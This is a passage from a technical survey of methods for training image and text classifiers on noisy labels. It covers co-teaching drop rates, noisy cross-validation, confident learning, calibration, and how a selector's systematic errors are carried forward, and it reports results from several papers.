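Setting τ below the noise rate hurts performance because there aren't enough clean examples to fill the selection. The improvement at τ = 1.25ε is more surprising. At τ = ε, the selection has 70 places for 70 clean examples, so every clean example that ranks too low leaves a place for a mislabeled one. At τ = 1.25ε, there are only 56 places, so 14 clean examples can rank too low without letting in a mislabeled one.

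Yao, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels*, used an automatic search to find good schedules for co-teaching. These schedules also dropped a larger share of examples than the noise rate. The researchers point out that an example with a large loss usually has a large effect on the weights, so keeping it is especially harmful if its label is wrong. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the network's score for the given label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. This is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The selected examples with the largest losses are therefore both the most doubtful and the most influential. Gui and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, likewise recommend keeping slightly less than the clean share.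 At 45% noise, their formula keeps 46% of the examples, so τ = 1.2ε.

A lack of training data, the explanation Han and colleagues give, probably doesn't fully account for the fall at 1.5ε. Each network still trained on about 19,500 digits per epoch, normally plenty for an accurate digit classifier. The networks may also have stopped predicting some digits. With 50% symmetric noise, accuracy also fell sharply at 1.5ε, from 98.62% to 79.43%. A network that recognised eight of the ten digits almost perfectly and never predicted the other two would score about 80%, and one that recognised seven would score about 70%. Heavy dropping could produce such a network: if a few classes have higher losses than the rest, they lose most of their examples, so the networks learn them even less well and their losses stay high.

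This is a conjecture, since Han and colleagues give no accuracy by class. Li and Wang did observe the pattern on skin lesions with 40% asymmetric noise: co-teaching never recognised three of the eight classes, yet its overall accuracy was 68.1%. However, their classes were very unequal in size, whereas MNIST's are nearly equal, and Li and Wang did not see the pattern on a more balanced data set.

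Accuracy seems to depend on the share of clean examples lost rather than on the ratio of τ to ε. With 20% symmetric noise, τ = 1.5ε dropped only 30% of the data and gave the highest accuracy of all, 99.39%. Across the three kinds of noise, accuracy kept rising as long as the selection had room for at least three quarters of the clean examples. Accuracy collapsed in the two cases where the selection had room for less than 60% of them.

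Under pair flipping, raising the drop rate from ε to 1.25ε added more than ten points, a larger difference than the 6.75 points between MentorNet and co-teaching in the main experiment. The drop rate can therefore matter more than the choice between these two methods, and Han and colleagues did not report MentorNet's results with a higher drop rate. But 1.25ε is not a safe rule, because they tried it only on MNIST and used correctly labeled test images to see that it was best. Overestimating a noise rate of 45% by a quarter helped a great deal, while overestimating it by half was nearly as bad as underestimating it by half.

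The length of the warm-up mattered much less. According to *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019), if T_k is too large, the network learns wrong labels before selection can exclude them, and if it is too small, selection drops examples based on their losses before the network has learned the main patterns. Han and colleagues tried T_k values of 5, 10 and 15, each with three shapes of curve. Under pair flipping, eight of the nine combinations gave between 87.29% and 88.43%. The exception, at 75.56%, combined T_k = 5 with an exponent of 0.5 on the epoch number. In Yao and colleagues' version of the formula, this schedule drops 20% of the images in the first epoch, more than any other combination. Dropping so many images that early may explain the low result, but Han and colleagues print the formula slightly differently, so this is uncertain.

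Researchers have tried several ways to handle an unknown noise rate. Han and colleagues suggest inferring it from a validation set, and noisy cross-validation can estimate it from held-out predictions. Yao and colleagues instead searched for the whole schedule of the share of examples to keep, using a validation set with correct labels. They included schedules outside co-teaching's formula, such as ones in which the kept share rises again late in training. On MNIST with 45% pair flipping, the best schedules within the formula averaged 93.27% accuracy, and those from the wider family averaged 95.47%. Each schedule they tried required a full training run. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) avoids the search by setting the drop rate for each mini-batch from the number of examples on which the two networks' predictions differ, with a maximum of 50%.

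A correct overall noise rate may still be wrong for each class. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes such a case in astronomy, where a classifier distinguishes real changes in the sky from false detections. Most of the wrong labels were in the "false detection" class. The labels for real events were comparatively clean because the researchers had artificially inserted those events into the images. Using a single drop rate for both classes risks discarding informative examples of real events along with the errors. Separate rates would help, but they are hard to apply within a mini-batch when there are many classes. With 100 classes, a mini-batch of 128 images has only one or two per class, which is too few to rank.

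## Noisy cross-validation, which keeps labels that a held-out model predicts

Co-teaching needs a drop rate, which is hard to set without knowing the noise rate. Chen and colleagues' noisy cross-validation does not need one. It keeps every example whose given label matches a held-out prediction, made by a network that did not train on that example. This selection happens before the final classifier starts training.

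### The single-pass algorithm

One pass has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves, D₁ and D₂.
2. Train a network on D₁.
3. Use it to predict the class of every example in D₂, and keep the examples whose given label equals the prediction.
4. Reset the network to new random weights, train it on D₂, and select examples from D₁ in the same way.
5. Combine the two selections.

A picture of a cat labeled "dog" stays in the data only if a network that never saw the picture also predicts "dog".

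Each example has to be outside the training set of the network that checks its label, because a network that has memorized its training labels predicts all of them, right or wrong. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-S, a pretrained image network, on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong. After two epochs, the network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels it had trained on. After 40 epochs they disagreed with only 0.6%, so a check at that point would have removed almost no labels.

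A network can't memorize a held-out example's label, however long training lasts. But it still memorizes the wrong labels in the half it trains on, and this changes its predictions for similar pictures in the other half.

### What a memorizing network selects

Chen and colleagues assume that a high-capacity network reproduces the label noise on new examples. If 30% of the cats in the half it was trained on are labeled "dog", it will predict "dog" for about 30% of the cats in the other half. In general, it predicts class j for an example of true class i with probability T_ij. The ideal network of the small-loss theory would not copy the noise. Noisy cross-validation using that network's top predictions would keep exactly the clean examples, as long as the correct label is the most common one in every class.

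They also assume that, within a true class, the prediction is independent of the given label. This is reasonable if cats were mislabeled at random, but not if both halves of the data contain the same systematic errors.

Under these two assumptions, the label and the prediction are like two separate draws from row i of the transition matrix. Both are j with probability T_ij², which gives three results for class i:

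- The share of examples whose label and prediction agree is Σⱼ T_ij².
- Label recall is T_ii, because a clean example stays only if the network predicts class i.
- Label precision is T_ii² / Σⱼ T_ij², the share of all agreements in which both the label and the prediction are correct.

If a data set has ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, 500 of 1,000 cats have the correct label. The network predicts "cat" for half of these, so noisy cross-validation keeps 250. The other 500 have wrong labels spread over nine classes. The network predicts any particular wrong class only 5.6% of the time, so the method keeps about 28 of them. Precision is 250/278, or 90%, and recall is 50%.

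With 40% asymmetric noise, 360 of the 600 clean examples stay. All 400 mislabeled cats carry the same wrong label, which the network predicts 40% of the time, so 160 of them stay too. Precision is only 69%, and recall is 60%. The formulas give these values for ten classes:

| Noise | Agreement | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 0.644 | 99% | 80% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 0.278 | 90% | 50% |
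| Symmetric, 80% | 0.111 | 36% | 20% |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 0.680 | 94% | 80% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 0.520 | 69% | 60% |

Noisy cross-validation keeps a mislabeled example when the held-out model predicts the same wrong label. This is rare with ten classes but common with two, because there is then only one wrong label to predict.

If the most common label in a class is the correct one, selection cannot lower the share of correct labels. No entry in row i of T exceeds T_ii and the row sums to 1, so Σⱼ T_ij² is at most T_ii, and precision is at least T_ii. But the gain can be small. With 45% pair flipping, selection raises the share of correct labels only from 55% to 60% and discards 45% of the clean examples.

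### Do networks really copy label noise?

Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier. They chose this network as a worst case because it is large enough to memorize easily, and trained it for 200 epochs on half of the corrupted data. On the other half, label precision closely matched the formulas for both symmetric and asymmetric noise. Agreement and recall were slightly lower than predicted at some noise rates, as expected when a network also makes ordinary mistakes.

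They also compared T with the network's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class for images of each true class. The two were nearly the same, even with 70% symmetric noise, when the network reached only 58% accuracy on its training labels. The training program randomly flipped and cropped the images, which makes individual labels harder to memorize. A network can therefore reproduce the pattern of noise without fitting every label.

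Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, described the same behavior in more general terms. In one experiment, they labeled the CIFAR-10 images only as "animal" or "object" and gave 30% of the cats the wrong label. They trained a network until it fitted every label. On new images, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects but made few such errors on other animals, although no label had identified which animals were cats. In another experiment, each image in a class had a 50% chance of keeping its label, a 20% chance of getting one wrong label and a 30% chance of getting another. The network's errors on new images had nearly the same pattern.

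Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that if a network fits its training labels exactly, its predictions will have the same distribution as those labels within any group of images that the network could learn to recognize from the same amount of data. The claim by Chen and colleagues is the case where the groups are the true classes. Nakkiran and Bansal prove their conjecture, under a mild condition, for a much simpler classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. If the closest match to a new cat is a cat labeled "dog", this classifier predicts "dog". For neural networks, the evidence for the conjecture is experimental.

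They also found two exceptions. A network whose training stops early has not fitted all the wrong labels, so it does not reproduce them all on new images. Combining several networks' predictions by voting also gives a result closer to the most common label for each kind of image, which is normally the correct one. Both exceptions help noisy cross-validation, because held-out predictions are most useful when they do not reproduce the label errors.

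### Shorter training and more networks

To save time, Chen and colleagues ran their selection experiments with ResNet-32, a smaller network, and stopped training after only 50 epochs. A single pass then gave better precision and recall than the formulas predict, which they attribute to less overfitting.

A formula by Wen, Kalander and colleagues (2021), in *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels*, makes the reason clearer. Let q be the share of held-out examples whose true class the network predicts. If both the label noise and the network's errors are symmetric over c classes, then

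precision = (1 − ε)q / [(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)/(c − 1)], and recall = q.

A network that copies the noise has q = 1 − ε, which gives the earlier formulas. If it instead predicts the true class of 80% of the images despite 50% symmetric noise, then with ten classes, precision rises from 90% to 97% and recall from 50% to 80%. With 40% asymmetric noise, if q is 80% and all the network's errors follow the common wrong label, precision rises from 69% to 86%. Recall falls when q is below 1 − ε. On a hard task with only 20% noise, a network that recognizes half of the images correctly would lose half of the clean examples, rather than the 20% given by the earlier formulas.

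One way to raise q is to train each network on more data. K-fold cross-validation, the scheme behind Brodley and Friedl's filters, divides the data into K parts and holds out one part at a time. With ten parts, each network trains on 90% of the data, compared with 50% when the data is split in half. Wen and colleagues found that increasing K improved both precision and recall on CIFAR-10, especially at high noise rates, although each increase helped less than the last.

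Their full method repeats ten-fold cross-validation five times with new random splits and keeps an example if its label matches at least two of its five held-out predictions. That takes 50 trained networks. It kept these numbers of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, shown beside the formulas' values for a single network that copies symmetric noise:

| Noise rate | Images kept | Clean among them | Precision | Recall | Formula: precision, recall |
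|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37,111 | 36,958 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 99%, 80% |
| 40% | 27,505 | 27,130 | 98.6% | 90.4% | 95%, 60% |
| 60% | 18,127 | 17,304 | 95.5% | 86.5% | 80%, 40% |
| 80% | 9,070 | 6,602 | 72.8% | 66.0% | 36%, 20% |

The extra networks account for only part of the gain. Wen and colleagues also trained on blends of pairs of images and their labels, which discourages memorization, and kept the version of each network that did best on a noisy validation set. Even with no label noise, the method discarded 6.7% of the images.

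Requiring two matches out of five is also less safe under asymmetric noise. If all five networks reproduce the noise and their predictions are independent, the rule would raise precision from 90% to 97% and recall from 50% to 81% under 50% symmetric noise. Under 40% asymmetric noise, it would lower precision slightly, from 69% to 67%, because a wrong label that each network predicts 40% of the time usually gets at least two matches. Requiring three matches would give a precision of 76%.

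The held-out models need not be neural networks. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) uses three-fold cross-validation with three different kinds of classifier. It gives each example one suspicion score per classifier, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the given label when trained without that example's fold.

### Estimating the noise rate

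Agreement can be measured without true labels, so it can be used to estimate the noise rate ε. For symmetric noise with c classes, Chen and colleagues set the measured agreement equal to (1 − ε)² + ε²/(c − 1) and solve for ε. With ten classes, an agreement of 0.278 gives a noise rate of 50%. The precision and recall formulas can then be used to estimate how clean the selection is.

The estimated noise rate depends on the kind of noise assumed. At 40% asymmetric noise, the expected agreement is 52%, and the symmetric formula converts this to a noise rate of about 28.5%. It would also put the precision of the selection at 98%, when the expected value is 69%. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments, but the risk is practical because Chen and colleagues used the symmetric formula in all their selection experiments, including one with 40% asymmetric noise. The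 asymmetric formula, (1 − ε)² + ε², is also ambiguous because noise rates of 40% and 60% give the same agreement, so using it to estimate the noise rate requires assuming that most labels are correct.

The estimate also depends on how much the network has memorized. If it predicted every true class correctly, agreement would be 1 − ε. At 40% symmetric noise, agreement would be 0.60, and the formula would estimate the noise at 23%. The formula therefore suits a network that reproduces the label noise, like the ResNet-110 in the first test, better than the briefly trained ResNet-32 that Chen and colleagues used for selection. Ordinary mistakes have the opposite effect, because they lower agreement and so raise the estimate. The two errors may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

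*Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) makes a weaker assumption. It measures the cross-validation error on random subsets of the data and uses each subset's error as a proxy for its noise rate, assuming the two are linearly related. A classifier's ordinary mistakes then matter less, as long as noisier subsets still have higher errors.

### Confident learning

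A single agreement rate hides where the disagreements are. If most of them are trucks that the network predicts to be automobiles, the noise is not symmetric. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, count the disagreements for each pair of classes. They also use the network's probabilities instead of only its top prediction:

1. Obtain a held-out probability for every class on every example, usually by four-fold cross-validation.
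2. For each class j, compute a threshold t_j, the average probability of j among the examples labeled j.
3. Assign each example to the class whose probability reaches that class's threshold. If several do, choose the one with the highest probability. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each pair of given label and assigned class, and scale the counts to match the number of examples with each label.

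The resulting table estimates how many examples of each true class carry each label, which is enough to calculate both T and the noise rate. In the default version, examples whose assigned class differs from their label are suspected errors.

The thresholds matter when a network is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for dogs and 0.45 for cats, and the network gives a picture a probability of 0.53 for dog and 0.47 for cat. Noisy cross-validation uses only the top prediction, so it keeps the picture if its label is "dog" and discards it if its label is "cat". Confident learning does the opposite, because 0.47 is above the threshold for cats and 0.53 is below the threshold for dogs.

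Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the mislabeled examples if the probabilities are ideal and T meets the diagonal-dominance condition that small-loss selection also needs. The top prediction works equally well then. The thresholds have an advantage when the probabilities contain errors that differ from class to class, because the method can still be exact if those errors stay within certain limits, while the top prediction can fail.

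The tests used CIFAR-10 with several random transition matrices. With 40% noise, removing the examples flagged by the thresholds gave a final accuracy of 86.6% to 86.9%. Removing examples whose label differed from the top prediction, which is much like one pass of noisy cross-validation, gave 83.2% to 84.2%. With 20% noise, the thresholds were better by one or two points. The whole threshold procedure took less than three hours, while the iterated version of noisy cross-validation took more than 20.

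Northcutt and colleagues report how well the method finds errors, and from this we can calculate how clean the remaining data are. In one setting with 40% noise, the method found 91% of the mislabeled examples, and 78% of the examples it flagged were mislabeled. The remaining data would therefore have a label precision of about 93% and a label recall of about 83%.

More recent tests are less favorable. Li and colleagues ran confident learning on 11 noisy image data sets, using four extra networks for each. The share of examples it flagged was close to the true noise rate, averaging 93% of it. But it still flagged 4.6% of the examples in CIFAR-100 with the original labels. It also did poorly under asymmetric noise. When they moved 40% of the labels in every CIFAR-100 class to a similar class, only 56% of the flagged examples were mislabeled. To find errors that confident learning misses, *Adaptive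 Label Error Detection* (2026) looks for outliers in a network's internal representation of the images instead of in its predictions.

### Alternatives to holding examples out

Held-out predictions require training extra networks, each on less data. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested whether these predictions improve the detection of mislabeled examples. They had each method flag a share of the data equal to the noise rate and measured what fraction of the mislabeled examples it missed. Held-out predictions did not consistently help, and most methods other than confident learning worked better with predictions on the examples used for training. The most reliable method averaged a network's probabilities for each example over all training epochs, then compared the given label's average with that of the most probable other class.

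This is consistent with the case for holding out, because an average over all epochs includes the early ones, when the network has not yet memorized the wrong labels, whereas noisy cross-validation uses only the predictions at the end of training. Averaging takes less computation than noisy cross-validation, but it requires recording predictions during training.

Li and colleagues show that label errors can be found even with a fully trained network. They look at the pattern of weight changes that each example would cause, ignoring the size of the changes, and flag the example if the pattern fits better under another label. This took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with about 23 minutes for confident learning. Average accuracy after retraining without the flagged examples was 90.2%, compared with 90.3% after confident learning.

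### Calibration

Confident learning's thresholds are a simple correction for unreliable probabilities. Calibration is a more direct one. It adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for instance, about 70% of the examples it gives a 70% chance of being spam really are spam. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on 19 text and tabular data sets whose wrong labels came from imperfect automatic labeling rules. They compared four detection methods, two of which use held-out predictions. One of these two scores each example by the share of held-out models that predict its label, so it is closely related to noisy cross-validation.

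Without calibration, the detectors removed too many examples from the smaller classes. In a collection of text messages, 90% of them legitimate, the five messages that one detector ranked as most likely to be mislabeled were all labeled "spam", and three of them really were spam. After calibration, the same detector found spam that the rules had labeled as legitimate. Across the 19 data sets, calibrated detectors removed examples from small and large classes at about the same rate, and the final classifiers had a significantly lower test loss with all four methods. A simpler adjustment, which only evens out the average probability of each class, made little difference.

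These experiments used linear classifiers, so they do not show whether deep networks would benefit. They also used correctly labeled examples, both for calibration and for choosing how much data to remove. When Chibane and colleagues calibrated on noisy labels instead, the results were worse than the uncalibrated ones about as often as they were better. They still describe calibration as consistently beneficial, but this result supports only the claim that noisy calibration does no harm on average. Calibration started to help with only a few dozen correct labels, and the benefit leveled off in the hundreds.

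## How the first model's mistakes are carried forward

Co-teaching and noisy cross-validation both check labels with a network that learned from those labels, or from others with the same kinds of error. If the network has learned a false rule, wrong labels that fit the rule pass the check. Those labels then become training data for the next epoch or the next network.

### The feedback loop

*Jump-teaching* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines selection bias as the tendency to favor mislabeled examples that the network has already selected and trained on. The bias begins during the warm-up, when the network trains on all the data and fits some of the wrong labels. It then selects these mislabeled examples as clean, and training on them makes it more likely to select them again. *SemiNLL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) calls this confirmation bias.

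A network that trains on several huskies labeled "wolf" will probably also have a lower loss on other huskies with that label, including some it rejected earlier. A correctly labeled picture that contradicts the mistake can't correct it if the picture is rejected, because rejected examples don't affect the weights. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) reports that the same process can widen differences between classes.

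Repeated training and selection can also improve the selection. Pan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) that removing some mislabeled examples gives the correct labels more influence on the model's weights, which makes the next selection cleaner. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the first selection is cleaner than the original data.

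How often a network should select examples is less clear. With 50,000 images in mini-batches of 128, co-teaching makes about 78,000 selections in 200 epochs. Ji and colleagues argue that each selection adds some error to the weights, so the error accumulates. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise by letting only a share of the selections take effect. Accuracy was best when 50% took effect and deteriorated badly at 80% and 100%. It was also lower at 30% than at 50%, which suggests that the number of selections is not all that matters.

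Wang and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that if a network selects examples only once per epoch, its mistakes persist for the whole epoch. They modified DivideMix, a method that separates examples by loss and trains on the doubtful images without their labels, to make a new selection for every mini-batch. With 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 43.25% to 58.07%, but at 20% noise it hardly changed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because DivideMix still learns from the images it rejects, while the small-loss selection that Ji and colleagues tested discards them.

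Training on the rejected images doesn't stop mistakes from being carried forward. DivideMix replaces doubtful labels with the networks' own predictions. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found that these predictions left many wrong labels uncorrected, so errors accumulated.

Label correction can add errors to the data. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* reports that correcting labels using only the first model's predictions raised the error rate from 19.0% to 20.1% on a set of news articles labeled by a language model. On a set of questions from Yahoo, a method that relabels examples to match similar ones raised the error rate from 40.0% to 48.4%. On aerial photographs with 35.9% wrong labels, keeping only one predicted class at each step reduced the error rate to 28.7%, while preserving the model's uncertainty by keeping the full set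 of probabilities reduced it to 21.2%.

### Random and systematic errors

If an annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button, nothing in the picture predicts the wrong label, so a held-out prediction will usually disagree with it. A partner network can also catch such random errors if it has not memorized the same wrong label. Chibane and colleagues likewise expect random slips to be fairly easy to fix, and errors on pictures that people find difficult to be harder to fix.

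Systematic label errors follow a pattern in the pictures, such as a background or a shape, and any network trained on the data can learn that pattern. Holding out a mislabeled picture doesn't help if many similar pictures in the training set have the same wrong label.

Networks also learn systematic errors faster than random ones. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the gradients, which determine how each example changes the network's weights. Random wrong labels produce gradients in many different directions, which largely cancel out. If annotators regularly label trucks "automobile", the gradients point in similar directions and reinforce each other, as they do for correct labels. The network then fits the wrong labels quickly, and their losses soon resemble those of clean but difficult examples.

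Pan and colleagues measured these effects on the noisiest version of the CIFAR-10 human labels. Early in training, the average step increased the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, even for mislabeled pictures. Later, the wrong labels had the stronger effect. This supports selecting examples early, but an average over all mislabeled pictures can hide a group whose wrong labels the network learns from the start.

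Some pictures don't show enough to reveal the error. In the aerial photographs, one railway station was labeled "stadium". The picture showed a large rectangular building with a red roof and little sign of a railway. None of the five correction methods tested in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* recovered the right label. Three changed it to "airport" and two left it as "stadium".

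### An invented example: wolves on snow

Both methods can make a data set worse. In an invented example, 100 images are labeled "wolf", of which 45 show wolves on snow, 15 show wolves on grass and 40 show huskies on snow. The data set also contains 160 correctly labeled images of huskies on grass. Every image with snow is therefore labeled "wolf".

A network that learned to recognize the animals would match 220 of the 260 given labels (85%), while one that learned the false rule "snow means wolf, grass means husky" would match 245 (94%). Training favors the false rule because it fits the labels better. The false rule would also score higher on a validation set with the same errors.

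Suppose the first model has learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture contains snow, and 85 of the 100 images labeled "wolf" contain snow. Small-loss selection keeps 60 of the 100, because 60 of the labels are correct. The model has about the same low loss on all 85 snow pictures, so the 60 it keeps are effectively a random sample of them. Noisy cross-validation keeps all 85, because a model that learned the same rule from other images predicts "wolf" for each one.

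| Selection from the images labeled "wolf" | Wolves on snow | Wolves on grass | Huskies on snow | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 45 | 15 | 40 | 60% | 100% |
| Small loss, 60 images | about 32 | 0 | about 28 | 53% | 53% |
| Noisy cross-validation | 45 | 0 | 40 | 53% | 75% |

Both selections are less clean than the original images. They also lack the 15 wolves on grass, the only pictures that contradicted the false rule. The rule fits every remaining label, so training a new network on either selection won't penalize it for learning the same rule.

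The small-loss theory fails here because it assumes that the probability of an error depends only on the true class. In the transition matrix, all wolves and 20% of huskies are labeled "wolf", which easily satisfies diagonal dominance. If the mislabeled huskies were a random fifth of all huskies, an ideal network would have a loss of 0 on the wolves and 1.61 on the huskies labeled "wolf". But the mislabeled huskies are exactly the ones on snow, not grass. Even an ideal network would give "wolf" a probability of 1 for every snow picture, so its loss would be 0 on both the wolves and the mislabeled huskies.

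Noisy cross-validation relies on a different assumption, that within a true class the prediction is independent of the given label. The model predicts "wolf" for 20% of all huskies, and these are exactly the ones that annotators labeled "wolf", so all 40 mislabeled huskies stay. If they were a random 20% of huskies, only eight of the 40 would stay, and precision would be 45/53, or 85%.

Splitting the data into more parts doesn't change this, since every part contains the same pattern. Exchanging selections with a partner network helps only if the partner hasn't learned the same rule.

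### Mislabeled easy examples

Real data sets contain milder versions of the same problem. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied wrong labels that a network learns early. They define an example's learning time as the first epoch in which the network predicts the given label for the second epoch in a row. Mislabeled easy examples are the mislabeled examples with the shortest learning times.

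To measure the harm done by mislabeled images that a network learns early, Yuan and colleagues gave 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, using instance-dependent noise. They trained a network on all the images, recorded when it learned each one, and divided the mislabeled images into five groups of 4,000, from earliest learned to latest. They then added each group separately to the 30,000 clean images and trained a new network on each mixture. Every mixture had the same noise rate, about 12%, yet the network trained with the earliest group had the lowest test accuracy. The same experiment on CIFAR-100 gave a similar result.

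Early selection therefore tends to keep the more harmful wrong labels, which label precision does not reveal.

Yuan and colleagues also used influence functions to estimate how much individual training examples raise or lower the loss on correctly labeled validation images. A positive score means that the example is harmful because it raises this loss.

| Group of 4,000 training images | Mean score | Median score |
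|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled, learned earliest | 4.96 | 4.48 |
| Mislabeled, learned last | 3.01 | 3.26 |
| Clean, learned earliest | −2.22 | −1.89 |

The difference between the two mislabeled groups is clear but moderate, at 65% by the mean and 37% by the median. Wrong labels that are learned late still do considerable harm.

To test whether the early errors were an accident of the first network's training, Yuan and colleagues trained a network on only the 30,000 clean images before showing it each mixture. It still learned the earliest group faster than the others, so the pictures themselves must make their wrong labels easy to learn. Yuan and colleagues write on their conference poster that such examples "are not random errors". One shows an airplane above a wide stretch of sea and is labeled "ship". Another, from CIFAR-100, has a mostly orange background and is labeled "orange".

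They then located these images in the network's feature space, where each picture is represented by the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. For each mislabeled image, they divided the distance to the center of its labeled class by the distance to the center of its true class. A ratio below 1 means that the image lies closer to the wrong class. At epoch 10, with 20% instance-dependent noise, the median ratio was 0.830 for mislabeled easy examples and 3.923 for the other mislabeled images. The ratio was below 1 for 53.8% of the first group and 5.4% of the second.

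This result follows partly from the definition. The final layer classifies an image by its features, so an image that the network already assigns to the wrong class tends to lie near that class. Perhaps more surprisingly, 46% of the mislabeled easy examples were still at least as close to their true class as to the wrong one. Many of them are borderline cases, which a better-trained network might classify correctly.

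### Early Cutting

Early Cutting, the remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, depends on that possibility. An early network may take the airplane for a ship because of the sea. If a later one recognizes the airplane, it will confidently contradict the label. The method therefore checks the early selection with the network's state at the epoch when it begins to overfit:

1. Train a network, record the learning times, and keep the examples with the shortest ones.
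2. Take the earliest two-thirds of these as candidates for removal.
3. Using the later state of the network, compute each candidate's loss on the given label, the probability of the predicted class, and how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the pixels.
4. Remove the candidates that are in the top 10% for loss, the top 20% for confidence and the bottom 20% for sensitivity to the pixels.
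5. Repeat the procedure on the remaining data, for three rounds in all, then train the final network from scratch.

The number of examples to keep still depends on the noise rate. At 40% noise, each round keeps about 84% of the data, which leaves 60% after three rounds. When a picture has both high loss and high confidence, the later network firmly assigns it to a class other than its label. The pixel test is meant to avoid removing clean examples that are just difficult, on the theory that the network's predictions for them are less stable.

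Yuan and colleagues compared three selections, each keeping 60% of CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 40%. Their asymmetric noise replaces labels with those of similar classes. The last column gives the number of extra images that Early Cutting removed.

| Noise | Accuracy, small loss | Accuracy, learning time | Accuracy, learning time with Early Cutting | Images removed (share mislabeled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
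| Symmetric | 83.01% | 89.39% | 89.66% | 98 (56%) |
| Asymmetric | 83.79% | 84.28% | 84.85% | 191 (95%) |
| Pair flipping | 84.16% | 84.71% | 85.88% | 161 (46%) |
| Instance-dependent | 82.87% | 83.12% | 84.31% | 300 (91%) |

The gains range from 0.3 to 1.2 points, even though the step removed at most about 1% of the selected images. Under instance-dependent noise, the share of wrong labels in the selection fell only from 12.52% to 12.06%, and more than 3,000 wrong labels remained. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the few removed examples were especially harmful.

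The pair-flipping result makes this explanation less certain. There, Early Cutting removed only about 74 mislabeled images and slightly more clean ones, yet accuracy rose by 1.17 points. The researchers don't report how much results varied between repeated runs for this comparison, so some of the gain could be chance.

Removing each criterion in turn shows that the loss criterion matters most. The full method reached 84.57% accuracy, compared with 83.12% without Early Cutting. Leaving out either the confidence or the pixel criterion lowered accuracy by about half a point. Without the loss criterion, accuracy fell to 82.36%, worse than not cutting at all, presumably because the method then removed images whose labels matched the later network's predictions.

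In the main experiments, Early Cutting's lead was much larger. On CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, it reached 69.94%, compared with 61.71% for Late Stopping and 59.52% for co-teaching. Early Cutting takes its selection by learning time from Late Stopping, which came earlier. However, the full system also trained two networks that learned from each other's predictions and used running averages to stabilize training, so the eight-point lead over Late Stopping can't be credited to the cutting step alone.

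On CIFAR-10, all three rounds of the step took about 70 seconds, less time than two epochs of training, although the repeated training around it takes hours. Changing the thresholds by a factor of up to four lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only image classification and have no theory of why errors learned early do more harm. They suggest that text has similar cases, such as a sarcastic complaint labeled "positive" because it begins with "Wow". They also warn that with very heavy noise or classes of very unequal size, the method could mistake unusual clean examples from a rare class for errors.

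More fundamentally, Early Cutting can remove a mislabeled example only if the later network predicts a different label. It might do so for the airplane labeled "ship" because the data contain thousands of correctly labeled airplanes, some presumably above water. In the wolf example, no husky on snow has the right label, so a later network may be just as wrong as an early one. Early Cutting can also remove at most a tenth of the selected examples in each round, which is too few if systematic errors make up half the selection.

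### How long to warm up

The mistakes the first selector starts with depend on whether the warm-up ends too early, before the network has learned the main patterns, or too late, after it has memorized wrong labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that even a linear classifier learns the true classes first and memorizes the wrong labels later.

The best time to stop is between these stages, when the network has memorized the smallest share of wrong labels. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) notes that this share can't be observed without the true labels, and proposes watching for the point where learning slows down, a sign that the network has fitted most of the clean examples. In one experiment this method gave a warm-up of 30 epochs, the same as a correctly labeled validation set gave. In another it gave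 40 epochs, and the validation set gave 50.

Such differences may matter little. Pan and colleagues tried warm-ups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 40% of them wrong. They tested small-loss selection alone and in combination with confidence tracking, which also keeps an example if the probability of its given label grows faster than that of every other class. These are the accuracies for a warm-up of 30 epochs:

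| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no selection | 77.94% | 52.82% |
| Small-loss selection | 86.63% | 60.22% |
| Small-loss selection with confidence tracking | 87.33% | 62.73% |

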